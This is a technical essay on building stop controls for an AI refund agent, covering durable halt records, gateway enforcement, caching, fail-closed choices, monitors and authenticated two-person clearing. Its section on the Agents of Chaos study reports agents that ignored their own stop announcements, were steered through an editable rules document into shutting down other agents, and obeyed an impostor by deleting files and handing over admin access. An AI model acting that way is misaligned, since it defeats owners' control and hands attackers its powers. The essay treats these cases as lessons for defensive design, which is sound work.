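4. The gateway checks the halt record before each refund, whether or not the workers got the message.

Notifying the workers before writing the record is risky, although it would seem faster. The workers would stop, and the officer would see refunds cease. But if the stop software then crashed before it wrote the record, the next restart would put the workers back to work because nothing would show that they had been halted.

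The officer's screen should show the halt as stored only after the database confirms it, because a write can fail. If confirmation does not arrive within a few seconds, the screen should show that the halt is unconfirmed and offer another way to stop the agent, such as disabling its identity.

A lost notification does little harm in this design, because the gateway refuses any refunds that the worker keeps preparing. If the database keeps copies of the record on several machines, the halt should be confirmed only once the copy the gateway reads includes it.

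A refund can still go out if the officer's halt is recorded a few milliseconds after the gateway checks for one but before it pays. At most three refunds, one for each worker, can go out this way. The shop can shorten this gap by making the check the last step before payment. The gap would be much longer if the gateway checked when a request arrived and then held it in a queue for a minute.

AEGIS makes the kill switch the highest-priority operation and forbids queuing it behind routine permission checks. This matters most when an agent is flooding the system with requests, which could otherwise delay the order to stop it.

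### Version numbers and old copies

A halt can disappear without anyone deciding to clear it. Suppose a deployment tool reads the refund agent's settings at 08:59, when the agent is running. The safety officer halts the agent at 09:00. At 09:01 the tool saves its copy with a new model name and the old status, "running", which overwrites the halt.

Version numbers prevent the deployment tool from overwriting the halt with old settings. Every trigger, clear or resume raises the agent's version number by one, and any change to existing halt data must include the version number that was read. The deployment tool read version 7, but the officer's halt then made it version 8, so the database rejects the tool's change and the tool has to read the settings again. It would be better still for the deployment tool to have no access to the halt status.

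The same check protects against a badly timed resume. A manager may see that the agent is cleared and press "resume" just as a colleague imposes a new halt. The manager's command carries the older version number, so the database rejects it. A halt command doesn't need this check because it adds a new record and overwrites nothing. It also should not fail because somebody else changed the settings a moment earlier.

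HUMMBL writes a complete new version of its file under another name and then swaps it in, which prevents an agent from reading a half-written file. The swap alone does not prevent an old copy from replacing a newer one. Timestamps are a poor substitute for version numbers, because the clocks on two machines can differ by more than the time between two changes.

The gateway should keep a record of the highest version it has read and refuse refunds if the database returns a lower one. This can happen when the gateway reads from a copy of the database that has fallen behind, or after engineers restore a backup. For example, if the database fails at noon and engineers restore the copy from midnight, the 09:00 halt is lost. The database then returns version 7, but the gateway has already read version 8, so it can detect that data is missing.

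This safeguard fails if the gateway restarts during the same outage and loses the number. The shop should therefore treat every agent as halted after restoring the halt database, until someone has compared the restored records with a separate log.

### An append-only log

The log holds every trigger, clear and resume in order. Append-only means that programs can add entries but cannot change or remove earlier ones. A correction is a new entry. For the day with two halts, it would contain the following:

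| Version | Time | Event | Made by | Halts still active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 09:00 | Trigger H-1042 | Safety staff | H-1042 |
| 9 | 09:20 | Trigger H-1043 | Finance staff | H-1042, H-1043 |
| 10 | 11:00 | Clear H-1042 | Safety staff | H-1043 |
| 11 | 15:00 | Clear H-1043 | Finance staff | None |
| 12 | 15:30 | Resume | Refunds manager | None |

Anyone can work out the agent's state at any time by reading the log entries up to then. At 12:00, for example, it was halted, and at 15:10 it was cleared but not yet running. After restoring a backup, engineers can rebuild the halt records the same way, provided the log was not in the database that failed. The database should save each change and its log entry together or save neither, because otherwise the two might not match.

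Each line of HUMMBL's log stores a time, a sender, a message type and the message text. The documentation tells programmers to write only through HUMMBL's own tool, because writing to the file directly could break the append-only rule. Such a rule protects against mistakes by cooperative programmers, but to protect against anyone else, the storage system itself must block edits, including those from the agents' accounts.

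The log should also include what happened at the gateway. AEGIS requires each later refusal to refer to the kill-switch record that caused it, which lets investigators separate these refusals from ordinary errors. Blycha and colleagues propose recording both when an agent loses its authority and when it stops. The interval between these two times is the best measure of whether the halt works. If the shop's log shows a halt at 09:00:00 and a last refund at 09:00:09, the gateway was probably relying on an old answer.

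### How long an old answer may last

Checking the database before every refund takes time, so a builder may have the gateway cache each answer, which means storing it and reusing it for a while. If the gateway caches a "not halted" answer for ten seconds, a halt imposed just afterwards has no effect until the ten seconds are up. Three workers that together issue 90 refunds a minute can issue 15 more in that time, worth up to $3,000. If halts arrive at random moments, the average is about half that.

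The shop has little reason to accept this loss, because ninety lookups a minute is a light load for an ordinary database. A company with thousands of agents making many small requests has a better case for a cache, and it can limit the loss by keeping the two possible answers for different lengths of time. The gateway can cache "halted" for a minute, since an outdated copy only delays the agent's return to work, but "not halted" for a second or less, since an outdated copy lets a halted agent make payments. Peryx caches both kinds of answer, which is more tolerable for software packages than for payments.

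The database can also send each new halt to every gateway at once, instead of waiting for the gateways to check. AEGIS recommends this because when gateways only check at intervals, one may refuse an agent while another still accepts it. Sending halts out shortens the usual delay, but messages get lost, so the shop also needs cached answers to expire, which limits how long the delay can last.

### When the gateway cannot read the record

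If the database is down or the network fails, the gateway cannot check whether the agent is halted. It can fail closed and refuse all refunds, or fail open and allow them.

The shop can estimate how much work failing closed would delay. A database that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At full speed, that delays up to 3,888 refunds, but none are lost because the claims stay in the queue. With 99.99% availability, the agent loses only about four minutes. If the halt records are in the same database as the orders, failing closed adds almost no delay, because the agent could not check claims during an outage anyway.

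Failing open is riskier than it looks from the same 43 minutes. If the agent is halted when the database goes down, the outage lifts the halt, and the shop could pay out up to $18,000 a minute until the connection returns. No one can record a new halt while the database is down, so the shop can't use its ordinary stop button during the time the agent is free to act.

As a rough comparison, if each late refund costs the shop a dollar in complaints and staff time, failing closed costs up to $90 per minute of outage. Failing open could lose $18,000 for each minute in which a halt should have been in force. Failing closed is therefore cheaper if the chance that the agent needs to be halted during an outage is above about 0.5%. An agent halted for eight hours a month is halted about 1.1% of the time, which is above that threshold. For an agent halted for one hour a month, the figure is 0.14%,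 which seems to favour failing open.

But that calculation is valid only if outages and halts are unrelated, and they often are related. A faulty agent may overload the database with requests, and an intruder who wants refunds to continue has good reason to cut the connection. An agent that pays out money should therefore fail closed by default, even when halts are rare.

### Where stopping is itself dangerous

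The balance between failing closed and failing open changes when an agent's inactivity can hurt people. For example, an agent might control the refrigeration in a vaccine warehouse. If the network fails and the enforcement point refuses every command, the vaccines may warm and spoil. Failing open would keep them cold but also leave a malfunctioning agent in control of them.

The builder can often avoid this choice by giving the essential job to something simpler. An ordinary thermostat can hold the warehouse at a fixed temperature while the enforcement point blocks the agent's commands. Failing closed is then safe again, though the warehouse runs somewhat less efficiently without the agent.

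If no such backup exists, the enforcement point can refuse most actions and allow a short list of protective ones. The refrigeration agent might still be allowed to increase cooling within a set range, but not to switch off units or release stock. HUMMBL has a mode like this, in which agents pause non-essential work but continue critical tasks. Blycha and colleagues also propose narrowing an agent's authority where ending it completely would cause a serious loss. People should draw up the list in advance and keep it short, because a faulty agent can still do harm with any action on it. For example, cooling vaccines too far can also ruin them.

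Another option is a grace period, during which the enforcement point keeps using the last answer it received for a few minutes before refusing further actions. Brief faults then don't stop the agent, and if the last answer was "halted", the agent stays halted. However, anyone who can cut the connection can delay a new halt by up to the length of the grace period. The period should be no longer than staff need to reach the warehouse and take over, and they should have a switch on site that works without the network.

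Even with these measures, the agent will sometimes lose its connection for longer than the grace period. If the warehouse cannot manage without its agent for 43 minutes a month, it also has no safe way to halt the agent on purpose, and the builder should fix that before deploying the agent.

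## Deciding who may trigger a halt

The shop should allow far more people to halt the refund agent than to clear a halt, because a durable halt record is useless if nobody creates it in time.

### Why triggering should be easier than clearing

If a clerk halts an agent that is working properly, customers get their refunds late, but if nobody halts a faulty one, the shop may never recover the money because the people who receive it may spend it or disappear.

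Many people should be able to trigger a halt and few should be able to clear one, because the shop wants the worried person to prevail in both cases. If twenty people hold both powers, the agent stops as soon as the most worried of them acts, but it can return to work as soon as the least worried decides the danger has passed.

Proving identity takes time, and the delay does more harm before a halt than before a clear. If a manager needs two minutes to log in, a faulty agent can pay out another $36,000 before the halt. Taking two minutes to log in before clearing the halt delays 180 refunds.

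### The threshold for halting

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is doing harm. C is the cost of a needless halt, and L is the loss that a justified halt avoids, minus the cost of the halt itself. Halting is a mistake if the agent is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C. Leaving the agent running is a mistake if it is faulty, so the expected cost of that choice is *p* × L. Halting is the cheaper choice when:

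*p* > C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless halt costs the shop $2,000, or about 22 minutes of stopped work at the earlier guess of a dollar for each late refund. If halting now prevents one minute of bad refunds, L is $18,000 and the threshold is 2,000 / 20,000, or 10%. Staff should then halt the agent even if they are almost 90% sure that nothing is wrong. If the fault would otherwise run for an hour, L is $1.08 million and the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

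The shop should do this calculation beforehand and give staff a plain instruction, such as "halt the agent if you see two refunds without order numbers". ISO 13850 rules out emergency stops that require staff to do the calculation while deciding whether to press the button.

According to a US Securities and Exchange Commission order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the brokerage's automated system was processing 212 small customer orders on August 1, 2012, when it started sending millions of orders into the market. Over 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute. The orders continued while technology staff tried to identify and fix the problem, according to Quimbee's case summary, also titled *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Even if a needless halt had cost Knight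 $1 million, a 9% chance of preventing one average minute of losses would have justified halting.

### Where stopping does harm

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of C, and for some systems C is huge or unknown. Suppose an agent controls drug infusions in a hospital, and a needless halt could do $500,000 in harm. If the loss avoided is still $18,000, the threshold is about 97%. On a power grid, a needless halt could cause a blackout, and a clerk beside a button cannot estimate the harm. Deaths are also hard to value in dollars.

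Stopping a system may cause harm that appears only later. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, Perez recounts, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, the pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town, where it derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. The firefighters had good reason to shut down a burning engine, but they needed someone to tell them that it was also supplying the brakes.

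Under California's rule for oil refineries, which followed a 2012 fire at a Chevron plant, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A California Legislature analysis of SB 966, a bill in the 2025–26 session, describes the same division but also lets contractors' employees recommend a shutdown. People who notice a leak can therefore recommend a shutdown without knowing how to carry one out safely.

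The effect of a passenger alarm on a train similarly depends on where the train is. Perez explains that on current carriages, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, while pulling it between stations sends a message to the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

People who recommend a halt need to see a quick response, though. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. A hospital that lets nurses request a halt should therefore show them that an operator has received the request and what the operator is doing about it. The refund shop can let any employee halt the agent directly, because stopping refunds does little harm.

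### Bystanders, staff and owners

People who are allowed to stop a machine may not do so. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. More than a dozen people passed in the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Two briefly tried to help him, but none of them pressed the emergency stop. An employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

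The transit authority afterwards told the public that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", Briefly News' *Why Is Nobody Helping?* reports. It also ran a campaign about the buttons. In July, the same escalator trapped a second rider, and somebody used the stop within about two minutes, Perez notes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but it is easy to copy. The shop should show new employees where the stop is, let them try it on a test agent and tell them they don't need permission to use it.

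Making the stop easy to find invites pranks. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing the stop buttons on its escalators for this reason, and ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. For agents that control physical equipment, a stop that requires an account can be as bad as a hidden one. Perez imagines a connected oven that overheats while the only person at home is a child with no login.

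An online shop's customers may be the first to notice a fault in its agent, but the shop often can't tell an honest customer from a fraudster or an automated program. It should let customers report problems and end their own conversations, but not halt the agent for everyone else.

Named staff know the system better than bystanders and can practise halting it, but a clear duty doesn't guarantee that they will act. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. Named staff also sleep and take holidays, so the shop needs somebody on duty whenever the agent is working, and a deputy who can act without first trying to reach that person.

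The agent's owner, meaning the manager who runs it and answers for its results, should be able to halt it too. But the owner is a poor choice as the only person with this power, because a halt hurts the owner's performance figures. Perez warns that whoever profits from a system may have little incentive to interrupt it. The owner should not be able to block a halt that somebody else triggered.

### Automatic monitors

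A monitor is ordinary software that watches an agent's actions and can respond faster than a person can read a warning. It must be connected to the enforcement point. Knight's tool for monitoring financial risk was not linked to order entry, according to Quimbee, so orders didn't stop automatically when the firm exceeded its preset limits. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges over its inadequate safeguards, the SEC (2013) announced.

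Whether a monitor should halt the agent or only alert someone depends on how often its alarms are false. Suppose the shop's monitor checks the refund agent once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 0.1% of checks. In 30 days, it makes 43,200 checks and raises about 43 false alarms. If it also catches one real fault in that time, about 2.3% of its alarms are real.

During the day, a clerk would see the alarm and could stop a real fault within a minute. The threshold is therefore 10%, and the monitor should alert the clerk and leave the agent running. At night, a fault might run for an hour before anybody noticed. This lowers the threshold to about 0.2%, so the monitor should halt the agent itself. Somebody on call must still be able to investigate and clear a false alarm, because the monitor is too unreliable to justify needless halts that last more than about four and a half hours.

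Alerts become less effective as people get used to them. In 2014, the control room at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas received several alarms during a gas release that killed four workers. Perez reports that operators blamed the high pressure on a common, long-standing problem.

Monitors are especially useful against slow drift, when no single action looks bad enough to justify a halt. If the refund agent's average payment creeps from $40 to $140 over a week, a clerk who reads a few claims a day may miss it, but a monitor that tracks the average will catch it. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they occurred.

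*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a component outside the agent pauses the session when, for example, a measurement crosses a set threshold or the agent's budget runs out. Neither the agent nor the application around it can suppress the pause. The protocol is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress rather than an agreed standard.

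The protocol then requests a decision from a series of designated people. If nobody answers in time, the component applies a preconfigured outcome, which can be to return the session to normal. An organization that wants the agent to stay halted must rule that outcome out. Otherwise, an agent that goes wrong at night could resume work because everyone was asleep.

### Agents that halt themselves or each other

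An agent may be the first to notice a problem, such as contradictory instructions, but announcing that it will stop does not halt it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing several agents that had email accounts, a chat service and control of their own servers. One agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept replying whenever a new person addressed it. It had no way to block messages or halt its own processing.

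The shop can give the refund agent a tool that adds a halt record, but no tool that removes one. Sato's draft similarly requires the outside component to pause the session when an agent declares that it needs human judgement, even if the rules would have allowed the agent's next action. Halts triggered by the agent should supplement other triggers and never replace them, because Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence.

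A second agent can also be a useful check. The claims checker, for instance, might notice the refund agent paying claims it had rejected. But anyone who can manipulate an agent can also use its power to halt others. In the same study, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow rules in a document the researcher could edit, then added a rule telling it to make other agents shut down. The agent tried to do so. The claims checker should therefore be able to halt only the agent whose work it checks, and every such halt should alert a person.

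### The stranger with the owner's name

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether an agent would obey a stranger posing as its owner. The stranger took the owner's display name in a channel where the agent had already refused the stranger's requests. The agent noticed that the account's permanent identifier had not changed and refused again. The stranger then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the display name as proof of identity. It complied with instructions to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access.

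The shutdown was the least harmful of these, because the real owner could have restarted the agent. The deletion destroyed its memory and settings, and transferring access gave the stranger control. A trigger should therefore stop the agent and do nothing else. If deleting files or changing privileges requires separate commands and strong proof of identity, a false trigger can only interrupt the agent's work.

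The agent also should not have been responsible for checking identity, because its model inferred who the owner was from a name and conversational tone. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent identifier in the agent's instructions, but note that this would be harder across platforms that lack stable identifiers. It would also leave the decision to the model. Perez argues that the agent should not be able to judge whether a valid command binds it, and that authentication should operate independently of the agent.

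This case shows that a stop command can be a way to take control of an agent if the same channel also accepts more dangerous commands. It isn't evidence of how often ordinary products would fail this way, because it involved one agent in an exploratory study that deliberately gave its agents broad powers.

### A local stop and a fleet-wide stop

A trigger should require more proof when a false one could do more damage. A needless halt of the refund agent costs about $2,000. If the shop has 50 agents and each costs as much to halt, a needless halt of all of them costs $100,000, which might well attract an extortionist.

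The shop can have both an easy local stop and a well-guarded fleet-wide one. The local stop could be a button on the wall of the customer service office. It needs no login, since only people in the office can reach it. The button's credential can only be used to add a halt record for the refund agent, not to read, change or clear any record. Someone who stole the credential could use it to stop refunds but not to steal money.

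The fleet-wide stop requires a personal account and a second proof of identity, such as a security key. Logging in takes longer than pressing the local button, so staff should press the button first and then log in to widen the halt. The local button should work without the login system, which may be down or under an intruder's control.

For the shop, the arrangement might look like this:

| Who triggers | What they may halt | Proof required | After repeated false triggers |
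|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the office | The refund agent | Access to the button | A supervisor investigates, but the button keeps working |
| Safety or finance staff on duty | Any agent, or all of them | Personal account and security key | A colleague reviews their halts |
| The monitor | The refund agent | A credential that can only add halts | Its alarms go to a person on call |
| The claims checker | The refund agent | A credential that can only add halts | Its alarms go to a person on call |
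| The refund agent | One conversation, or itself | A credential that can only add halts | Its alarms go to a person on call |

### False triggers and the people who make them

Any stop that is easy to use will attract some misuse. A British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each, according to figures Perez cites. British railways have kept the alarms and fine people who use them "without reasonable cause". The shop can expect a similar trade-off. If each of 20 employees needlessly halts the refund agent once a year, the shop loses $40,000, but a single justified halt that comes three minutes sooner saves up to $54,000.

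Software can trigger halts much faster than a prankster, so it needs a rate limit. Sato's draft notes that an attacker could use its paused state for a denial-of-service attack, which disables a system by overwhelming it, and includes guidance on rate limits. But an attacker can also exploit a badly designed limit. If the shop accepted only three halts a day for the refund agent, a thief could use them up with false alarms, then steal money while nobody could halt the agent.

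A rate limit on halts should apply to whoever triggers the halt, not to the agent it stops. If the claims checker raises three false alarms in an hour, its next alarm can go to a person on call, while the wall button and the monitor can still halt the agent. The shop should never reject a human's halt because of a rate limit.

Investigators need to know where each halt came from, but an open stop makes this difficult. Perez observes that when anyone present can stop an escalator, it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did. The wall button can record its location and the time. The shop can ask for a name and a reason after the agent has stopped, and the halt record can mark the reason as "not yet given" until someone supplies it. If someone had to spend half a minute typing an explanation before the agent stopped, it could issue another 45 refunds in that time.

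Employees will hesitate to use the stop if they expect trouble for being wrong, and the 10% threshold means they will often be wrong. Of ten halts made at exactly that threshold, nine on average will be needless. Those nine cost $18,000, and the tenth saves enough to make up for it. A manager who treats each needless halt as a mistake teaches staff to wait until they are sure, by which time the agent may have paid out far more.

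US law already protects some workers who err on the side of safety. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), Perez notes, the Supreme Court recognized a right to refuse work that an employee reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. The shop's stakes are only financial, so its own policy should promise not to discipline anyone for a halt based on a reasonable suspicion, judged by what the person knew at the time. A central budget should also cover the cost of a needless halt, so that the clerk who pressed the button doesn't have to explain poor monthly results to the refunds manager.

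## Authenticating the person who clears a halt

The wall button that halts the refund agent needs no login, because a false halt costs the shop only about $2,000. A false clear can cost $18,000 a minute once somebody resumes the agent. Suppose any computer on the office network can clear a halt by sending a short command, "clear H-1042". The safety officer can then end a halt in seconds, but so can a contractor, a clerk with a long queue, or a thief who has been collecting bad refunds and finds the command in the engineers' notes. Any of them could override the veto even if the halt record survives every crash and restart.

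### Missing authentication and missing authorization

A command that clears a halt without checking who is running it has a weakness that security engineers call "missing authentication for a critical function". It is listed as *CWE-306* in a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. The entry covers any program that asks for no proof of identity before an operation that requires one.

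Engineers usually leave such a command open by accident. A common mistake, according to the entry, is to authenticate people on the main channel and then open a second channel that is assumed to be private. The shop's dashboard might require a login and then pass the clear command to a separate program with its own network address. If that program accepts every request because its developers expected only the dashboard to call it, anyone who calls it directly skips the login.

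Missing authentication is common in industrial equipment, including equipment that exists to stop dangerous processes. MITRE lists a safety instrumented system whose network protocols had no authentication. Such systems shut down a plant when readings become dangerous. MITRE also cites a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in products from ten makers of industrial control equipment. Products from several of the makers had no authentication for critical functions.

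Missing authorization, described in MITRE's *CWE-862*, is a different fault, in which a program never checks whether users are allowed to do what they ask. One of its examples is a message board that checks a user's password, then displays any message the user requests by number, including other people's private messages. A page for clearing halts built the same way would accept a night-shift colleague's password and then lift any halt whose number the colleague typed.

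A list of people allowed to clear a halt is useless if the program doesn't verify who sent the request. A typed name, such as the one entered in HUMMBL's release command, doesn't prove who typed it.

Checking a person's role may not be enough, because MITRE warns that roles may fail to protect users from others with the same role. If the safety and finance staff all have the role "clearer", a safety officer could clear the finance staff's halt, H-1043. The program has to check whether a rule allows that person to clear that particular halt, and refuse if no rule does.

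MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorization fourth, up from ninth a year earlier, and missing authentication 21st, up from 25th. Rank alone doesn't settle which to fix first, because the list also links missing authentication to 11 entries in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and missing authorization to none. The figures cover all kinds of software, so they can't show which fault is more common in halts for agents.

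Both checks have to cover every way of ending a halt, even if nobody calls it a clear. A database administrator can edit the halt record, an engineer can restore an old backup or point the refund agent at a payment service that has no gateway, and somebody may give the agent a new identity. AEGIS's *AIAM-1* (2026), the draft specification that contains the revocation rules described earlier, forbids reinstating a revoked permission and requires a new grant that goes through the full authorization process. Its worked example names the person who triggers the kill switch, but nobody who approves the replacement identity. In a system like that, anyone who can issue identities can clear a halt. The shop's halt already covers new identities, because it names the agent itself.

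### A clear, step by step

Suppose engineers have repaired the order-number check, and at 11:00 the safety officer wants to clear H-1042. A sound procedure would work as follows:

1. The officer logs in with a security key, a small device that holds a secret number, called a private key, and never releases it.
2. The clearing service, a program separate from the agent, checks that the officer may clear this particular halt.
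3. The service displays the halt record, with its reason and scope, and any other halts on the agent.
4. The officer writes a reason for the clear. The service adds this to a short statement, which the security key signs.
5. The service checks the signature and everything in the statement. It then clears the halt and writes the log entry in a single database change.
6. The service notifies the person who imposed the halt and the staff who work with the agent. The agent stays stopped until somebody resumes it, which requires evidence that the repair worked.

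A digital signature is a number the device computes from the statement and the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the statement has changed. The officer's statement might read: "Clear halt H-1042 on the refund agent, all workers, as shown at version 9. Reason: order-number check repaired. Single-use number 58213907. Valid until 11:10."

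Each element prevents a different misuse:

| Element | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|
| Security key | An intruder clears the halt with a stolen or guessed password |
| Check of the person against the halt | A clerk clears it, or a safety officer clears a finance halt |
| Display of the halt and its reason | An authorized person clears the wrong halt, or doesn't know that a colleague suspects fraud |
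| Signature | Somebody alters the statement on its way to the service, or the clearer later denies sending it |
| Halt identifier and version | Somebody uses an approval for H-1042 to end H-1043, or to end a halt that has changed since the officer read it |
| Single-use number | Somebody sends a copied statement again, or a hurried manager signs a stack of approvals in advance |
| Expiry time | Somebody keeps an approval and uses it days later, when the facts are different |
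| Log entry | Somebody clears the halt and conceals it |

The service should issue the single-use number only when it displays the halt, so that people can't sign a clearance in advance. It should also log refused attempts to clear a halt. AEGIS requires such logging for unauthorized attempts to revoke an agent's access. A series of refused attempts may be the shop's first sign that somebody has stolen a password.

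MITRE advises against writing custom authentication routines when a framework or operating system already provides them. The shop can buy the login and the signing, but it will probably have to write its own check for matching the person to the halt, since no general product comes with the information that H-1043 belongs to the finance staff.

### What a signature leaves unproved

In Sato's draft protocol, an outside component pauses an agent until a person decides what to do. The protocol requires a signed decision, much like the officer's statement. The signature covers the event's identifier, the person, the decision and the time. The component must reject a decision from anyone who isn't on the list for that event or whose signature doesn't match their registered key.

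Earlier versions of the draft claimed that the signature also prevented replay, in which somebody copies a signed message and sends it again. The current version corrects this. A copied message still has a valid signature, because the named person did sign those words. A separate rule prevents replay by having the component accept one decision per event and reject any later one, even an identical one.

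That rule would usually protect the shop, since H-1042 can only be cleared once. But suppose the officer signs the statement, the connection drops before it arrives, and a colleague then reports another bad refund. The officer changes their mind, but the halt is still active and a valid approval to clear it is still somewhere on the network. A single-use number lets the service cancel that approval. The expiry time helps after engineers restore a backup, when H-1042 may be active again and an old approval would otherwise match it.

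A signature over an identifier also doesn't establish what the identifier referred to. If H-1042 covered three workers when the officer read it and somebody has since widened it to every agent that can make payments, a signature over "H-1042" alone would be valid for either version. Sato's draft therefore has the component sign its original request too, and has anyone relying on a decision check the two signatures together. The shop's statement includes the scope and the version number for the same reason.

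The officer also has to trust the screen. Malicious software on the officer's computer could display H-1042 while sending the security key a statement about H-1043, and most security keys have no display that would reveal the switch. An agent could also phrase its request to sway the reviewer, so Sato's draft requires the component to replace loaded wording with a neutral summary. The clearing page should therefore take its text from the halt record that staff wrote, not from the refund agent's account of what went wrong.

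The written reason is the weakest of these protections, because software can check that it exists but not that it makes sense. It still gives investigators something to compare with the facts. Sato's draft requires a written reason whenever someone terminates a session, but only in certain high-stakes cases when someone lets the agent continue. This makes some sense because termination is hard to undo. For a halt that staff can lift, the shop should instead require a reason for every restart and none for stopping the agent.

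### The two-person rule

A security key does not protect against a dishonest or careless officer, and the officer's own computer may show them false information. Requiring a second person's approval helps with all of these risks. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, calls this dual authorization. The entry, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorized people to approve chosen commands before they run, to reduce insider threats.

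The drawback is that two people are harder to reach than one. Suppose the shop has five clearers and can reach each of them 70% of the time. The chance of reaching nobody is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so the shop can reach at least one clearer 99.8% of the time. The chance of reaching exactly one is 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or 2.8%, which leaves a 96.9% chance of reaching two or more.

The same arithmetic applies to theft. If each of the five clearers' credentials has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The chance of getting at least two is 0.4%. The 0.4% is slightly too high, because it includes cases where the shop replaces the first stolen credential before the second is stolen.

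| Clearers | One reachable | Two reachable | One credential compromised in a year | Two compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.3% | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 96.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 14.9% | 1.0% |

If one person can clear a halt alone, each additional clearer makes the shop easier to rob. Requiring two people lets the shop add clearers at little risk. Two of eight clearers are available slightly more often than one of five, and the exposure to theft is about a ninth as large.

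With five clearers, the two-person rule also seems worth its cost. Suppose staff halt the agent once a month, and failing to find enough clearers delays the clear by four hours. At the earlier guess of a dollar for each late refund, that delay costs up to $21,600. The rule makes such a delay 2.8 percentage points more likely, adding about $7,300 a year. It also reduces the yearly chance of exposure by 9.2 percentage points. If every exposure led to an hour of bad refunds, worth $1.08 million, the rule would save almost $100,000 a year. Many stolen credentials will never lead to a false clear, because the thief must know what the credential opens and find a halt worth ending. The rule saves more than it costs if more than about 7% of exposures lead to such a loss.

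The two approvals needed to clear a halt must come from different people, so the service has to count people rather than credentials. Otherwise, one officer with a spare key could approve twice. Both people must sign a statement about the same version of the same halt. Adding someone to the list of people who can clear halts must also take two people, because otherwise a dishonest officer could enrol a friend or a made-up employee and use that account to give the second approval.

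One person can clear a halt that the monitor imposed, provided the monitor keeps running. The monitor raises about 43 false alarms a month, and waking two people for each would soon make them careless. If the fault was real, the monitor would catch it again within about a minute, at a cost of up to $18,000. Clearing a halt that a human imposed, or any halt that covers every agent, should take two people.

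### When two people are not independent

All of these percentages assume that reaching one clearer, or stealing one credential, does not change the chance of reaching or stealing another, though in practice it often does.

Clearers tend to be asleep at the same time. If the shop can reach each of the five only 20% of the time at three in the morning, it can reach at least one 67% of the time and at least two only 26% of the time. A yearly average doesn't show this drop, which matters when a monitor raises an alarm at night. The remedy is a rota that always has two people on duty, since five more clearers in the same time zone would sleep through the same hours. Holidays, a company meeting or a phone network failure can also make several people unavailable at once.

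Several clearers' credentials can also fail at once. A convincing phishing email may reach all five clearers on the same morning, or their security keys may come from the same defective batch. An administrator of the login system is a more serious risk, because that person may be able to create both approvals. If a thief has a 1% yearly chance of taking over the administrator's account, two-person exposure rises from 0.4% to about 1.4%. The shop would then gain more from protecting that account than from adding a third approver.

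The two clearers can also collude or trust each other too much. NIST suggests that organizations consider rotating the duty so that the same pair doesn't always work together. Choosing the two from different departments is probably even better, because a refunds manager and a refunds clerk worry about the same queue.

A second clearer who approves without reading adds delay but no safety. In an example from Sato's draft, a person approving purchases goes from 45 seconds per decision to under three after 40 approvals, and the component then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes. Clears are much rarer than purchases, so fatigue is less likely to be why a clearer approves without reading, but the shop can still watch for the same drop in decision time. It can also have each clearer write a reason before seeing the other's.

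### The factory lock

Somebody still has to decide which two people should clear a given halt. AI laws give little guidance on this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully specified when operation may resume. Factories and stock exchanges have dealt with the question for longer, and they answer it differently.

In American factories, a worker who repairs a machine first locks the breaker or valve that cuts off its energy, so that nobody can start it while the worker's hands are inside. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, governs this practice. Each lock shows who fitted it, and that person must remove it. When several people work on a machine, each adds a personal lock, and the machine stays off until the last one is removed. The shop's separate records for H-1042 and H-1043 work the same way.

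The rule also distinguishes a lock from a tag, which is a printed warning such as "Do Not Start". OSHA requires employers to teach workers that a tag provides no physical restraint and may create a false sense of security. For the refund agent, the gateway's refusal serves as the lock, and a staff chat message asking everyone to leave the agent off is a tag.

The person who imposed a halt knows what worried them, so they are a good judge of whether the problem is over. But requiring that person makes the halt harder to clear. If one of the two clearers must be the officer who imposed H-1042, and the other can be any of the remaining four, the chance of finding both is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3⁴), or 69%, compared with 97% for any two of the five.

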